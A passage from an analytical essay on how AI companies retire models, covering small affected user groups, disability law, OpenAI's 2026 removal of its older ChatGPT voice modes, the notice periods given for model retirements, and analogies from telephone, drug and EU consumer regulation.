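| Cut-off or group | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| People who chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026 | 0.1% of users |
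| US limit for a rare disease | 0.06% of the population |
| EU limit | 0.05% of the population |
| England's limit for the special route | 0.002% of the population |
| People who would lose something irreplaceable in the example service | 0.001% of users |

GPT-4o's share was above the US and EU limits, but that share included everyone who chose the model on a given day. Orphan drug limits are based on the number of people who have the disease, whether or not they take the drug. A company should likewise count the affected group. If the example service adopted England's limit of 1 in 50,000, it would review any affected group of up to 10,000 people, so the group of 5,000 would qualify.

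A user group that falls below the threshold should get a review, not automatic protection. Small groups need a review because averages and A/B tests miss them, and larger groups with equally severe losses deserve the same consideration. Reviewers can then ask what NICE asks about patients: how badly they would be affected, whether anything else would work and how much this product helps.

The company also has to guard against slicing its users into small groups. A drug company gains by making a group look small enough for special help, whereas an AI company that wants to retire a model could divide the people who depend on it into novelists, researchers and disabled users, then dismiss each group as tiny. It should count everyone with a severe loss together before deciding whether the total matters.

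Spreading the cost over many people can make it affordable to serve a small group. Suppose keeping the old model in the example service costs $10 million a year. That is $2,000 for each of the 5,000 people who need the model most, $20 for each of the model's 500,000 users and two cents for each of the service's 500 million users. Few of the 5,000 could pay $2,000 a year, but the service could spread the cost over all its users, as a tax-funded health service spreads its costs over taxpayers. A research funder might also pay part of the cost of a model that scientists need for comparisons, much as US taxpayers pay part of the cost of orphan drug trials.

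Protection can also have conditions and an end date. The EU's proposed seven-year limit and the four years of data on cerliponase alfa give decision-makers a reason to check whether the protection is still justified. A company could keep a model for a year, study how people use it and whether replacements have improved, and then decide again.

### Where the comparison fails

A doctor can diagnose a rare disease using examinations, tests and an international list of conditions. There is no comparable way to test whether a person depends on GPT-4o or just likes it. Users' own reports still have some value, since NICE accepts patients' reports of their quality of life when researchers collect them in a standard way. But a company that offered special access based on attachment alone would have no reliable way to tell who qualified. It would exclude people who needed the model if it required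 strict proof, and admit anyone who preferred the model if it required none.

The costs differ too. The company has already paid most of the cost of developing an old model, so it only needs a way to pay for running it, not a high price or seven years without competitors as an incentive to create it. NICE also has a good reason to cap the number of eligible patients, because each may cost the NHS hundreds of thousands of pounds. An extra user of a running model usually costs little, so a similar cap would exclude people without saving much.

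Governments pay for drugs because they have accepted responsibility for their citizens' health. An AI company has no general duty to provide a model for everyone who benefits from it, and its users haven't agreed to subsidize one another. Users who object to paying for somebody else's model can switch to a competitor, which limits how much of the cost a company can spread across its users.

NICE also publishes its criteria, lets patient groups and companies appeal, and doesn't keep the money it saves by refusing a drug. An AI company that reviews its own retirement decision benefits directly if it finds that nobody has a severe need. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would make such a finding easier to trust, especially if the company had published its test for severe need before choosing which model to retire.

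## Meeting duties to disabled users

An AI company may have legal duties to disabled users, and these duties don't depend on usage share. A court looks at whether a disabled person can use the service, what change would make that possible and what the change would cost.

One disabled person's need can be enough to legally require an accommodation. Casey Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder that made walking a course painful and dangerous. He asked the PGA Tour to let him ride in a cart at tournaments where everyone else had to walk. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), even though hardly any other player needed a cart.

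### The tests in US law

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to private businesses that serve the public. To bring a claim, a person must have a disability, meaning a condition that substantially limits a major activity such as seeing, speaking or thinking. Someone who just prefers a model's old voice has no claim.

The person then has to identify a reasonable modification, which is a change to the business's policies or practices that they need in order to use the service. Some courts also consider how well the change would work and what it would cost.

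The business can refuse if it proves that the change would fundamentally alter what it offers. The PGA Tour argued that walking tired the players and was therefore part of the contest. The Court found that walking wasn't essential to tournament golf, and that Martin was more tired with a cart than his competitors were without one.

Businesses must also provide auxiliary aids, such as captions or text that a screen reader can speak aloud, to people who need them to communicate. Here a business has a second defence, undue burden, which means significant difficulty or expense. Under the regulations, this depends on how the cost compares with the resources of the business and, where relevant, its parent company, not on the cost per person helped.

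Keeping the old model in the example service costs $10 million a year. If the service earns $10 billion a year, that is 0.1% of its revenue. The cost sounds extravagant when divided among disabled users. If 1,000 of the 5,000 people who would lose most are disabled, it comes to $10,000 a year for each of them. But comparing the cost with revenue is closer to what a court would do.

| Test | What the business must do | When it can refuse | Whether the number of users matters |
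|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable modification (ADA) | Change a policy or practice that keeps a disabled person from using the service | Fundamental alteration | Not a defence in itself |
| Auxiliary aids (ADA) | Provide aids that make communication effective | Fundamental alteration or undue burden | Not a defence; the company's resources matter more |
| Accessibility requirements (European Accessibility Act) | Make covered services accessible | Fundamental alteration or disproportionate burden | One factor when weighing cost against benefit |

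Title III mostly governs access to what a business sells, not the choice of what to sell. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a camera shop can't refuse to serve disabled customers but doesn't have to stock cameras designed for them. An AI company could argue that a retired model is a product it no longer stocks.

A user could reply that the product is ChatGPT and that an old voice mode is a means of access to it, like a ramp into a shop, rather than a separate product. This argument is stronger for an interface than for a model such as GPT-4o, because the model's answers are a large part of what the company sells. Disability law is therefore more likely to protect a way of operating a chatbot than the way a particular model responds.

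### Whether the ADA covers a chatbot

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to a "place of public accommodation", such as a restaurant, shop or theatre. Congress passed the Act in 1990, before most people had used a website, and US courts still disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that exist only online.

US courts have disagreed about whether disability law covers online services that have no connection to a physical place. In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts let deaf customers sue Netflix over missing captions, although they watched it at home. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a similar claim in an unpublished ruling because Netflix's service had no such connection. The same court let a blind man sue Domino's in 2019 because its website and app helped customers buy pizza from its restaurants.

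OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and their chatbots aren't an extension of any shop. A disabled user who sued in California would therefore probably lose on whether the ADA covers the chatbot, before a judge considered the modification or its cost. The user would have a better chance in Massachusetts. The Justice Department said in 2022 that the ADA covers businesses' websites, but it has not issued detailed technical rules for them, and courts don't have to accept its view.

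California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, covers all kinds of businesses and allows damages of at least $4,000 per violation. But if the ADA doesn't apply, the user must prove intentional discrimination. In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), a California appeals court held that a company's failure to fix a website it knew was inaccessible did not prove such intent.

The ADA can also affect chatbots through the organisations that buy them. A state university that gives its students ChatGPT has duties to disabled students, and an employer has duties to disabled staff. If OpenAI retires a model that a disabled employee needs, the employer may have to find another tool. These duties don't require OpenAI to restore the model, but large customers can ask for accessibility guarantees in their contracts.

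### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a list of products and services that includes computers, smartphones, consumer banking, e-books and online shopping, but not chatbots.

Parts of a chatbot service can still fall under the Act. Its definition of e-commerce covers websites and apps through which consumers make contracts, so a company that sells subscriptions in the EU has to make its sign-up and payment pages accessible. It is much less clear whether the Act also covers the conversations that subscribers pay for. A bank that answers customers through a chatbot has a clearer duty, because the Act lists consumer banking among the services it covers.

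Where the Act applies, a company can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter the service or impose a disproportionate burden. To claim a disproportionate burden, it must compare the cost of accessibility with its total costs and turnover, and with the estimated benefit to disabled people. That last comparison takes account of how much and how often people use the service. A small number of users can therefore weaken the case for an expensive change, but the company must consider that number alongside the other figures.

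The procedure is useful even for companies outside the Act. The Act requires a company to write down its assessment, keep it for five years and repeat it when it alters the service. The company can't use low priority or lack of time as an excuse.

The Act sets out what people must be able to do, such as operate a service without speaking or without much strength in their hands. It doesn't entitle anyone to a particular model or voice. ChatGPT's text box helps people who can't speak, and its voice feature helps people who can't type, but someone who is too weak to type and speaks slowly could have difficulty with both.

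### The counter-case of *Alexander v. Choate*

The strongest precedent for a company defending a uniform change is *Alexander v. Choate*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1985. To save money, Tennessee planned to cut the hospital days its Medicaid programme paid for from 20 a year to 14. The same limit applied to everyone, but in the 1979–80 financial year, 27.4% of disabled Medicaid patients who used hospital services needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients.

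The patients proposed that Tennessee limit the length of each stay instead of the yearly total. The Court let the state keep its plan. It accepted that a neutral rule can sometimes discriminate unlawfully, but held that a greater effect on disabled people is not enough to prove it. Disabled people must still have "meaningful access" to the benefit. The Court found that they did, because they could use the same 14 days as everyone else, and 14 days would be enough for 95% of disabled people eligible for the programme.

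The Court worried that if the state had to choose the best option for disabled people whenever it changed a budget, it would have to study the effect of every change on every disability. An AI company that changes its products every few weeks could make the same argument.

The case concerned an older law that bans discrimination in federally funded programmes, but courts often use its reasoning in ADA cases. They have also found limits to that reasoning. Hawaii used to quarantine every incoming dog for 120 days to keep out rabies, which left blind visitors without their guide dogs. In *Crowder v. Kitagawa* (1996), the Ninth Circuit held that this denied them meaningful access to public services and sent the case back to decide whether Hawaii could reasonably modify the rule.

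A workaround doesn't always provide meaningful access. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled against the US Treasury over banknotes that blind people could not tell apart, although many coped by folding notes or asking strangers.

Roughly speaking, disabled people in Tennessee got less of a service, while those in Hawaii lost the means to use it. A company planning to retire a model needs to know which of these would happen to its disabled users.

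### ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voices

OpenAI's retirement of two older ChatGPT voice modes shows how hard this can be to judge. The company introduced the original, later called Standard, in 2023.

| Mode | How it works | What happens on 11 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One system transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes an answer and a third system reads it aloud | OpenAI removes it |
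| Advanced | A single model handles the audio directly but waits for the user to finish | OpenAI removes it from the menu but keeps it running for video and screen sharing |
| Live | The GPT-Live model listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a text model | It becomes the only option for ordinary voice chats |

OpenAI first tried to retire Standard voice mode in August 2025. In a release note reproduced by Devicebase, it promised to make voice "more accessible and useful for everyone" and gave users 30 days before moving everyone to Advanced. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* gave the final day as 9 September.

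Many objections were about the voice's character. In *Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user compared the change to replacing a favourite audiobook narrator. Others described practical losses. Standard read out full answers from the text model, while Advanced gave shorter and shallower ones, so people who worked hands-free got worse help. One user found long answers visually exhausting to read. In *Concern*, another forum post, a user preferred speaking because it suited "the way my brain works", and had built custom GPTs whose connections to other software did not work in Advanced.

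The petition *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface* described the clearest accessibility problem. Its author used Standard voice mode to communicate when too weak to type. The replacement didn't show what the author had said, and it interrupted when their speech was "slow or broken".

On 9 September, the day Standard was due to end, OpenAI reversed its decision to retire the mode. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, the company had heard that Standard was "special to many" and would keep it while addressing some of the feedback in Advanced. It gave no new retirement date. OpenAI removed voice from its Mac app on 15 January 2026 but kept it on the web, phones and Windows, as 9to5Mac's *You’ll soon lose access to ChatGPT’s Voice feature on macOS* (2025) had reported it would. The Mac app now has voice again.

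OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that users could interrupt it naturally and pause without being cut off, and that it would send questions to OpenAI's newest text models. If it works as described, it addresses two of the main complaints about Advanced.

At some point OpenAI labelled Standard "legacy". In the forum post *Standard voice now marked legacy. please keep standard voice!*, a user who had found no timeline asked when it would end. On 30 October, OpenAI's help page still didn't mention a retirement. On 10 November, the company announced that it would retire both older modes on 11 December, giving users 31 days' notice.

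### Nearly all voice users

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the decision by saying that voice use had almost doubled since July and that virtually all voice users were now on GPT-Live. OpenAI did not publish how many people still used the older modes.

In July, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, which turns a recording into text. If 100 million of them used Voice and 99% of those had moved to Live, a million people would remain on the older modes, or 100,000 if 99.9% had moved.

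Growth alone could also have halved the older modes' share, if the number of voice users doubled and all the new ones started on Live.

OpenAI said it wanted to simplify by improving one voice experience instead of maintaining three, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT Voice Modes Retire 11 December* (2026). The company acknowledged that some people were used to the older styles and might find the change difficult. This treats the problem as one of habit, which is accurate for many users but not for someone whose speech impairment causes the new mode to interrupt them.

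TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the objectors as a small but vocal group. One of them, a business owner who runs a Reddit community of more than 1,100 members, started the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). It asks OpenAI to offer Standard alongside Live and argues that steady pacing and predictable turns matter to people who rely on speech.

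The petition also advises supporters against describing ChatGPT as a partner or only companion, or saying they can't cope without a voice, because OpenAI might treat this as a safety problem. It encourages them to write about work, accessibility and subscriptions instead. This makes their messages harder to interpret, because some people may present a preference as an access need and others may leave out the loss that matters most to them.

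### The exception for video

OpenAI made one exception. McNeal (2026) explains in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that Advanced will keep powering phone camera and screen sharing features because Live can't yet support them. OpenAI hasn't said when Live will take over. EconoTimes notes that the company also hasn't explained how people will open the features once Advanced leaves the menu, which is a serious omission for anyone who finds buttons with a screen reader.

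The exception helps blind users, whether or not OpenAI made it for them, because they can point a phone at a shelf and ask what is on it. OpenAI kept the old system for this function because it found that Live couldn't do the job, regardless of the share of people who had moved to Live.

InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also move certain corporate customers later, including those that use the US government's FedRAMP security standard. Custom GPTs lose Advanced voice on 11 December.

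OpenAI had not changed the date by 30 November. That day, 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026) reported that people still using either mode would be switched to Live automatically.

### How disabled people use AI

Research on AI as assistive technology gives some idea of what these users could lose, although most studies are small. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's live video. The tool described static scenes well but changing ones badly, and it sometimes got distances wrong or invented details. The participants still found ways to combine it with their other methods of getting around. Losing such a tool would matter, but its errors are a reason not to assume that an older mode is safe because people depend on it.

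In *OpenAI live stream discussion* (2024), on a forum for blind users of Apple devices, a man whom OpenAI had filmed using GPT-4o wrote that he couldn't express how much it would change for blind people. Another member feared that an emotional voice would become tiring during everyday tasks. People then had to learn the new interface, and Adams and Di Blasi ran a workshop to teach it to blind and low-vision people (*ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Demonstration*, 2025). A person who has learned an interface by ear may need far longer than a sighted user to learn its replacement.

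A voice that helps one disabled user can hinder another. *Improving Accessibility for Disabled Users in ChatGPT*, written by a user with Parkinson's disease who found a robotic voice hard to follow, calls an expressive voice a necessity. The forum member who worried about fatigue wanted a less expressive one.

For people with speech impairments, timing is often the main problem. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that speech recognition often cut them off or misunderstood them. Adjusting a commercial system with recordings from 91 people who stutter made it cut speakers off 79% less often. This suggests that a company can fix much of the problem if it tests for it.

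The American Foundation for the Blind asked people what they hoped for from AI. Only 2.4% of responses were specifically about accessibility, compared with 11.4% that asked for more reliable assistants. One of the accessibility responses came from a person who stutters and wanted more time to speak. A company that ranked requests by popularity would put this one near the bottom, even though having that time could determine whether the person can use the product at all.

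Fewer studies cover neurodivergent people and voice. In a 2024 study of text chat, Jang and colleagues asked 11 autistic adults to discuss problems at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and with a human whose identity the researchers disguised. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a job coach who reviewed its advice thought some of it was questionable. The disabled GPT-4o users whom Duchesne and Xu surveyed likewise reported large benefits that nobody had measured independently.

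### Applying the tests to the voice retirement

If the person who is too weak to type and speaks slowly sued OpenAI, they could probably show a disability. In California, they would probably still lose because ChatGPT has no physical premises. In a court that applies disability law to online businesses, the case would depend on how well Live works for them.

The older complaints don't settle this, because they concern Advanced. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that earlier systems used a small model, called a turn detector, to guess when a person had finished speaking. If it guessed too soon, the system cut the person off. GPT-Live no longer uses a turn detector in this way, so it may be much better for people who pause often.

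OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, describes the feature more cautiously. A user can ask Live to wait until they are ready, but long pauses and background sounds may still make it respond. According to the page, ChatGPT's replies appear on screen as it speaks them, but a transcript of the whole conversation is available only afterwards. Live may therefore not solve the other problem in the 2025 petition, which was that the author couldn't see what the system had heard. Live also has no exact speed control, and users have to approve some actions on screen rather than by voice.

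OpenAI would rely on *Alexander v. Choate*. Disabled users keep the same Live mode, typing and Dictation as everyone else, and most can use at least one of these. The daily limits on Live are particularly close to the limit in that case. Plus subscribers get three hours in any 24, a limit that matters far more to someone who can't type. But it is the same for everyone on the plan, just as every Medicaid patient in Tennessee got the same 14 days.

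The user would rely on *Crowder*. If Live keeps interrupting them, three hours of it are no more useful to them than a hotel room in Hawaii is to a blind visitor who can't bring a guide dog. Typing isn't an alternative for someone too weak to type, and Dictation handles only their side of the conversation. If Live does keep interrupting them, the user has the better argument.

They would be wise to ask for a modest modification to Live instead of demanding Standard forever. They could request a setting that makes Live wait until the user taps the screen or says a chosen word, and text showing what it has heard. OpenAI would struggle to call this a fundamental alteration, because it has offered turn-based conversation since 2023. The request also avoids the argument about the camera shop, as it concerns how people operate the current product.

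OpenAI hasn't published the cost of adding a pause setting or of keeping Standard until the setting is ready. Keeping Standard would mean maintaining a separate chain of systems, although the company still needs speech transcription for Dictation. It will keep running Advanced for video either way. A company of OpenAI's size would probably struggle to prove that a pause setting is an undue burden.

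The law is less help to people who want an original voice such as Spruce or Vale because they find it comforting. OpenAI offers voices with the same names in Live, and a judge would probably see the difference as a matter of taste. The user with Parkinson's has a stronger claim if they can show that they can understand one voice but not another.

A user who sues under Title III can ask a judge to order a change but can't get damages, and 31 days leaves very little time to find a lawyer and obtain an order before the mode disappears. OpenAI could find out sooner than any court whether people with speech impairments can use Live by asking a few dozen of them to try it. It could then delay removing Standard if some of them couldn't hold a conversation.

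### From text telephones to real-time text

US telephone regulators have managed a similar transition away from a technology that most people never used but some couldn't do without. From the 1960s, deaf people and people with speech impairments made calls on text telephones, or TTYs, which turned each typed letter into tones and sent them down an ordinary phone line. Only one person could type at a time, so callers typed "GA", for "go ahead", to end their turn.

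TTYs worked badly on newer networks, which carry calls as packets of internet data. These networks compress sound in ways designed for speech and sometimes lose packets. The effects are barely noticeable in a voice but can garble the tones a TTY sends for a letter. Many deaf people had also moved to texting and video calls, so a phone company looking only at usage had good reason to drop TTYs.

In December 2016, the Federal Communications Commission let mobile carriers stop supporting TTYs on these networks if they provided real-time text instead. Real-time text sends each character as the user types it, so both people can write at once and an emergency caller doesn't have to finish a message before anyone sees it. The largest carriers had to start offering it by the end of 2017, and smaller ones by the middle of 2020.

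The FCC also required real-time text to work with the older TTY system, so that its users could call people who still had TTYs, emergency services, and the relay operators who read text aloud to hearing people. Carriers had to convert between the two formats, even though TTYs could display only a limited set of characters. This let people who had not yet bought a new device keep using the phone network.

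OpenAI's change is technically similar to the move to real-time text, since both replace a system in which people take turns with one in which both sides can communicate at once. Real-time text was plainly better for most callers. But a person with slow speech may need fixed turns, so Live could remove a feature that is useful to them along with an old limitation.

The comparison is limited because a phone call needs compatible equipment at both ends, whereas OpenAI controls everything except the user's device. The FCC could also impose conditions on phone companies because US law gives it power over them. Its accessibility rules for newer messaging services cover communication between people, which probably excludes chatbots. No regulator has told OpenAI what Live must do before the company can retire Standard.

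OpenAI could still adopt the same condition voluntarily, as it has for video. It would list what disabled people do with Standard, such as finishing a sentence after a long pause or checking what the system heard, and keep it until they can do the same in Live.

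## Giving notice that people can use

After a company decides to retire a model, it still has to set a date and tell people. Users who hear early enough can prepare while the old model still works, which can prevent some losses even if the decision stands. But the notice has to reach the people who depend on the model and tell them what they need to know.

### How long people need

Some users need time to test a replacement. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. This can be slow because rare failures are hard to find. By the rule of three, a person needs about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the replacement fails on fewer than 1% of tasks. Someone who does ten of these tasks each working day would need six weeks.

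Others need to save their work. Exporting old chats may take an afternoon, but a user might also want the old model to write instructions and sample answers for setting up a new one. The old model can only do this before its retirement date.

People who rely on a model for emotional support may have to join a waiting list for a therapist, or gradually spend more time with friends or a support group. Anyone who wants to object has to find out about the retirement, try the replacement and explain what went wrong. The company then needs time to consider the objection, and people need time to adapt if it says no.

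The times below are rough estimates.

| What people need to do | Shortest reasonable notice | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Test a replacement | 6 weeks for one person, 6 months for an organisation that has to rebuild and approve a system | The exact name of the model, the date, a replacement and its known differences |
| Save their work | 1 month | What they can export, how to do it and whether they can still do it after the retirement |
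| Find other support | 3 months | Crisis contacts and a way to reach a human |
| Object | 3 months | Who will decide, by when, and what would change the decision |

Occasional users also need longer notice. Suppose someone opens an old model once every three months, and the company announces the retirement only inside the app. With 15 days' notice, they have about a one in six chance of seeing the announcement in time. With 60 days, the chance is about two in three, and with three months they are almost certain to see it, though they may have only one session left.

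Three months' notice is therefore a sensible minimum for a chat app, and six months for an API. Keeping the old model in the example service costs $10 million a year, so three months would cost about $2.5 million, or half a cent per user. Longer notice also prolongs any harm the model is doing, so credible evidence of danger can justify a shorter period.

### What companies promise

| Provider | Notice for established models | Notice for previews |
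|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, or 3 months for specialised versions and image models | Sometimes as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | No separate minimum |
| Google's Gemini API, in 2025 | Advance notice of no stated length | At least 2 weeks |
| Microsoft's Azure, in 2025 | At least 60 days | At least 30 days |

OpenAI's specialised models include versions for chat, programming and long research tasks. The company can shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

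Some companies also give an earliest possible retirement date when they launch a model. Anthropic will keep Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. In 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, promised to keep established models for at least 365 days from launch. Its policy now refers to a standard life of 18 months. These dates are useful because people see them before they build anything around the model. A model may stay available past its date. The earliest date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic has not yet announced its retirement.

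People who use chat apps have much weaker promises. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o without saying how much, and subscribers got 15 days. OpenAI gave 31 days' notice for its older voice modes. Anthropic's 60-day notice period did not protect people who used Claude Opus 4.1 in the Claude app, which lost the model the same day the release notes listed it as deprecated. Programmers who pay for GitHub's Copilot got 25 days' notice before they lost GPT-4.1, according to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026).

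These policies cover only retirement, so a company can follow all of them and still, without notice, change a model's behaviour or start routing some of its conversations to another model.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Anthropic has given at least its minimum notice in all 11 retirement announcements on its list, which goes back to September 2024. But its notice periods have shrunk from about six months for Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus in the first half of 2025 to between 60 and 62 days in each of its last six announcements. A developer who expected six months based on those earlier retirements would now get about a third of that.

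OpenAI's record is more mixed.

| Models | Announced | End of access | Notice given | Minimum in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
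| GPT Image 2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 3 months | 3 months |

The notice for GPT Image 2 meets the minimum only because OpenAI changed its policy. In early August 2026, the three-month category did not include image models, so an established image model should have had six months' notice. OpenAI had given its previous image models about that much in June. By the time it listed GPT Image 2 for retirement, the policy allowed three months for all image models. A written minimum is much less useful if the company can shorten it for models that people already use. It would be fairer to apply a shorter period only to models released after the change.

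OpenAI has also brought forward a deadline it had already announced. It had said that existing customers could start new fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further on a developer's own examples, until 6 January 2027. It then moved the deadline to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Customers who had planned to start jobs over the Christmas holidays could no longer do so.

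### The end of GPT-4o on the API

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave developers 92 days' notice that it would shut down the last fixed snapshots of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027. With six months' notice, the shutdown would have been on 14 April.

The six-month rule was public by early August. Its wording at that time used GPT-5.3-Codex as an example, so it cannot have been much older than the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the API, shows that the model was added on 24 February 2026 and has no entry announcing the rule between then and early August. Developers may therefore have learned of the rule only if they happened to read the deprecations page.

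The models fit none of the categories that allow shorter notice. The independent site endoflife.date, which tracks when software loses support, includes all four in a list that leaves out previews. The name "mini" probably does not make a model a specialised version, since OpenAI gave GPT-5 mini six months' notice.

That leaves the exception for safety or compliance, which OpenAI has not publicly invoked. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the announcement gives less notice than the policy requires and does not explain why. If a safety problem were serious enough to halve the notice period, OpenAI would probably not have left the models available for another three months. A compliance deadline is possible, but OpenAI could have disclosed it.

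A developer complained on OpenAI's forum in October that the shutdown lacked the required notice. Nobody had replied by mid-November, and late that month the shutdown was still set for January.

OpenAI's three months' notice is more than Anthropic promises, and many developers can switch in that time. The company had also begun retiring older GPT-4o snapshots in April, so the announcement can't have been a complete surprise. But developers plan around the notice period a company publishes. A small business that trusted the policy and scheduled a review every six months could find that its software stopped working between reviews.

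The loss is greatest for people who fine-tuned one of these models, because their versions end on the same day as the original. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI will have no other model they can repeat the training on. They may have to rebuild with another company or try to get the same results from written instructions.

OpenAI could still keep its promise by moving the date to 14 April. It already plans to run GPT-5.1 until the start of April, although each model needs its own hardware. If OpenAI has a reason for the shorter notice period, it should publicly explain why.

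### The Codex shutdown of March 2023

OpenAI has given much shorter notice. On 20 March 2023, it told developers that it would shut down its Codex models, which wrote code, on 23 March. Killed by OpenAI, an anonymous website about the company's discontinued products, also records three days' notice.

Codex was a free trial service, and a company can reasonably warn people not to build a business on a free trial. But researchers had used it in published studies, partly because it was free and performed well. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned that other researchers would no longer be able to check those studies or build on them.

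Three days' notice was too short even to finish work in progress. Suppose a researcher has tested a new way of prompting Codex on 1,000 programming problems, and a reviewer asks how it performs on 1,000 more. The researcher has to run both the new and old methods on the extra problems with the same model. If they switch to another model, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or the model, so they have to start the whole comparison again. Reviewers often ask for such tests months after a researcher submits a paper.

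After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it was unclear who would qualify or how long the access would last. The offer was still useful, but OpenAI would have saved researchers a lot of worry by including it in the original notice.

Four months later, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire some of its older text models. Its current policy would still allow a shutdown much like that of Codex, because a preview can end with two weeks' notice, though OpenAI warns developers not to use previews for critical work unless they can switch models quickly. Researchers often can't follow that advice, because they may need to study the newest model, which may be available only as a preview.

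### Phone services and medicines

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a telephone company in the United States needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission to end a service. The company must also write to its customers and tell them how to object. To decide whether ending the service would harm the public, the FCC looks at how much people need it, whether the alternatives are adequate, what those alternatives cost and how much the company would lose by continuing.

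This is less strict than it sounds, because an application is normally approved automatically after 31 or 60 days unless the FCC intervenes. But customers can send their objections to the FCC, which has the power to stop the change.

In 2016, the FCC also adopted a test for companies that wanted to replace traditional phone lines with newer technology. To qualify for quick approval, a company had to show that:

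- the new service would be about as reliable as the old one;
- emergency calls and services for disabled people would still work;
- the new service would work with important equipment, such as alarms and medical monitors.

The FCC has since moved to make it easier to end old services. In 2018, it gave companies another way to qualify if customers had a suitable internet phone service and at least one other option. In July 2025, it proposed relaxing its rules further so that companies could spend less on old copper networks. That aim is legitimate, and it is much like an AI company's wish to free hardware for newer models. Still, the 2016 test is better than counting the remaining customers, because one household with a medical monitor can show that the replacement is inadequate.

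US drug law lets companies stop making a medicine without permission, but it requires early warning for drugs that keep people alive or that treat or prevent debilitating conditions. The company must tell the Food and Drug Administration at least six months ahead, or as soon as practicable if that is impossible, and give its reasons.

The FDA can't make the company continue production. It publishes the warning, and it can speed up its review of an alternative or ask other manufacturers to make more. If a company fails to give notice, the FDA can send it a letter and make the letter public, but it can't fine the company.

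An AI company could also warn organisations that can help its users. If it told disability groups and research funders six months before it retired a model, they could test replacements for people who lack the time or skill to do so themselves. Competitors might adapt their products to attract the users the company is about to lose. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a doctor knows which patients take a drug, but nobody outside the company has a list of people who depend on a model.

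### The right to leave under EU law

Article 19 of the European Union's Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, gives consumers some protection when a company changes a digital service. The company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. It must tell consumers clearly about the change and can't charge them for it.

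If a change does more than minor harm to a consumer's access to the service or use of it, the consumer can end the contract free of charge. The company has to tell them about the change and this right reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They have 30 days to leave, starting from the notice or the change, whichever comes later. They can get back any money they have paid for the time after they leave.

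Suppose a person in Vienna pays €240 for a year of a chat app, mainly to use one model, and the company retires that model after four months. If the loss is more than minor and the person cancels at once, the company owes them €160 for the remaining eight months.

A court might find the loss only minor. The directive's introduction says companies and courts should judge the effect objectively, by the purpose of the service and what is normal for services of its type. A company could argue that people expect an AI chat app to change its models. A subscriber would have a better case if the company had advertised the old model as part of the plan, or if the replacement couldn't do something important that the old model could. A subscriber who only misses the old model's manner would probably find it harder to win.

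The right to leave also does little for people who cannot find the same thing elsewhere, because they get their money back but still lose the model. A more useful part of Article 19 removes the right to end the contract if the company lets consumers keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and it still works as agreed. This gives companies a reason to keep the old version available to people who want it.

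The directive can also protect people who provide personal data instead of paying money, so it may cover some free users. When consumers leave, the company generally has to return material they created with the service, such as images or documents, if they request it. Privacy law covers their personal data separately. A good retirement notice would explain how to get both the material and the data.

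### When the notice reaches the wrong person

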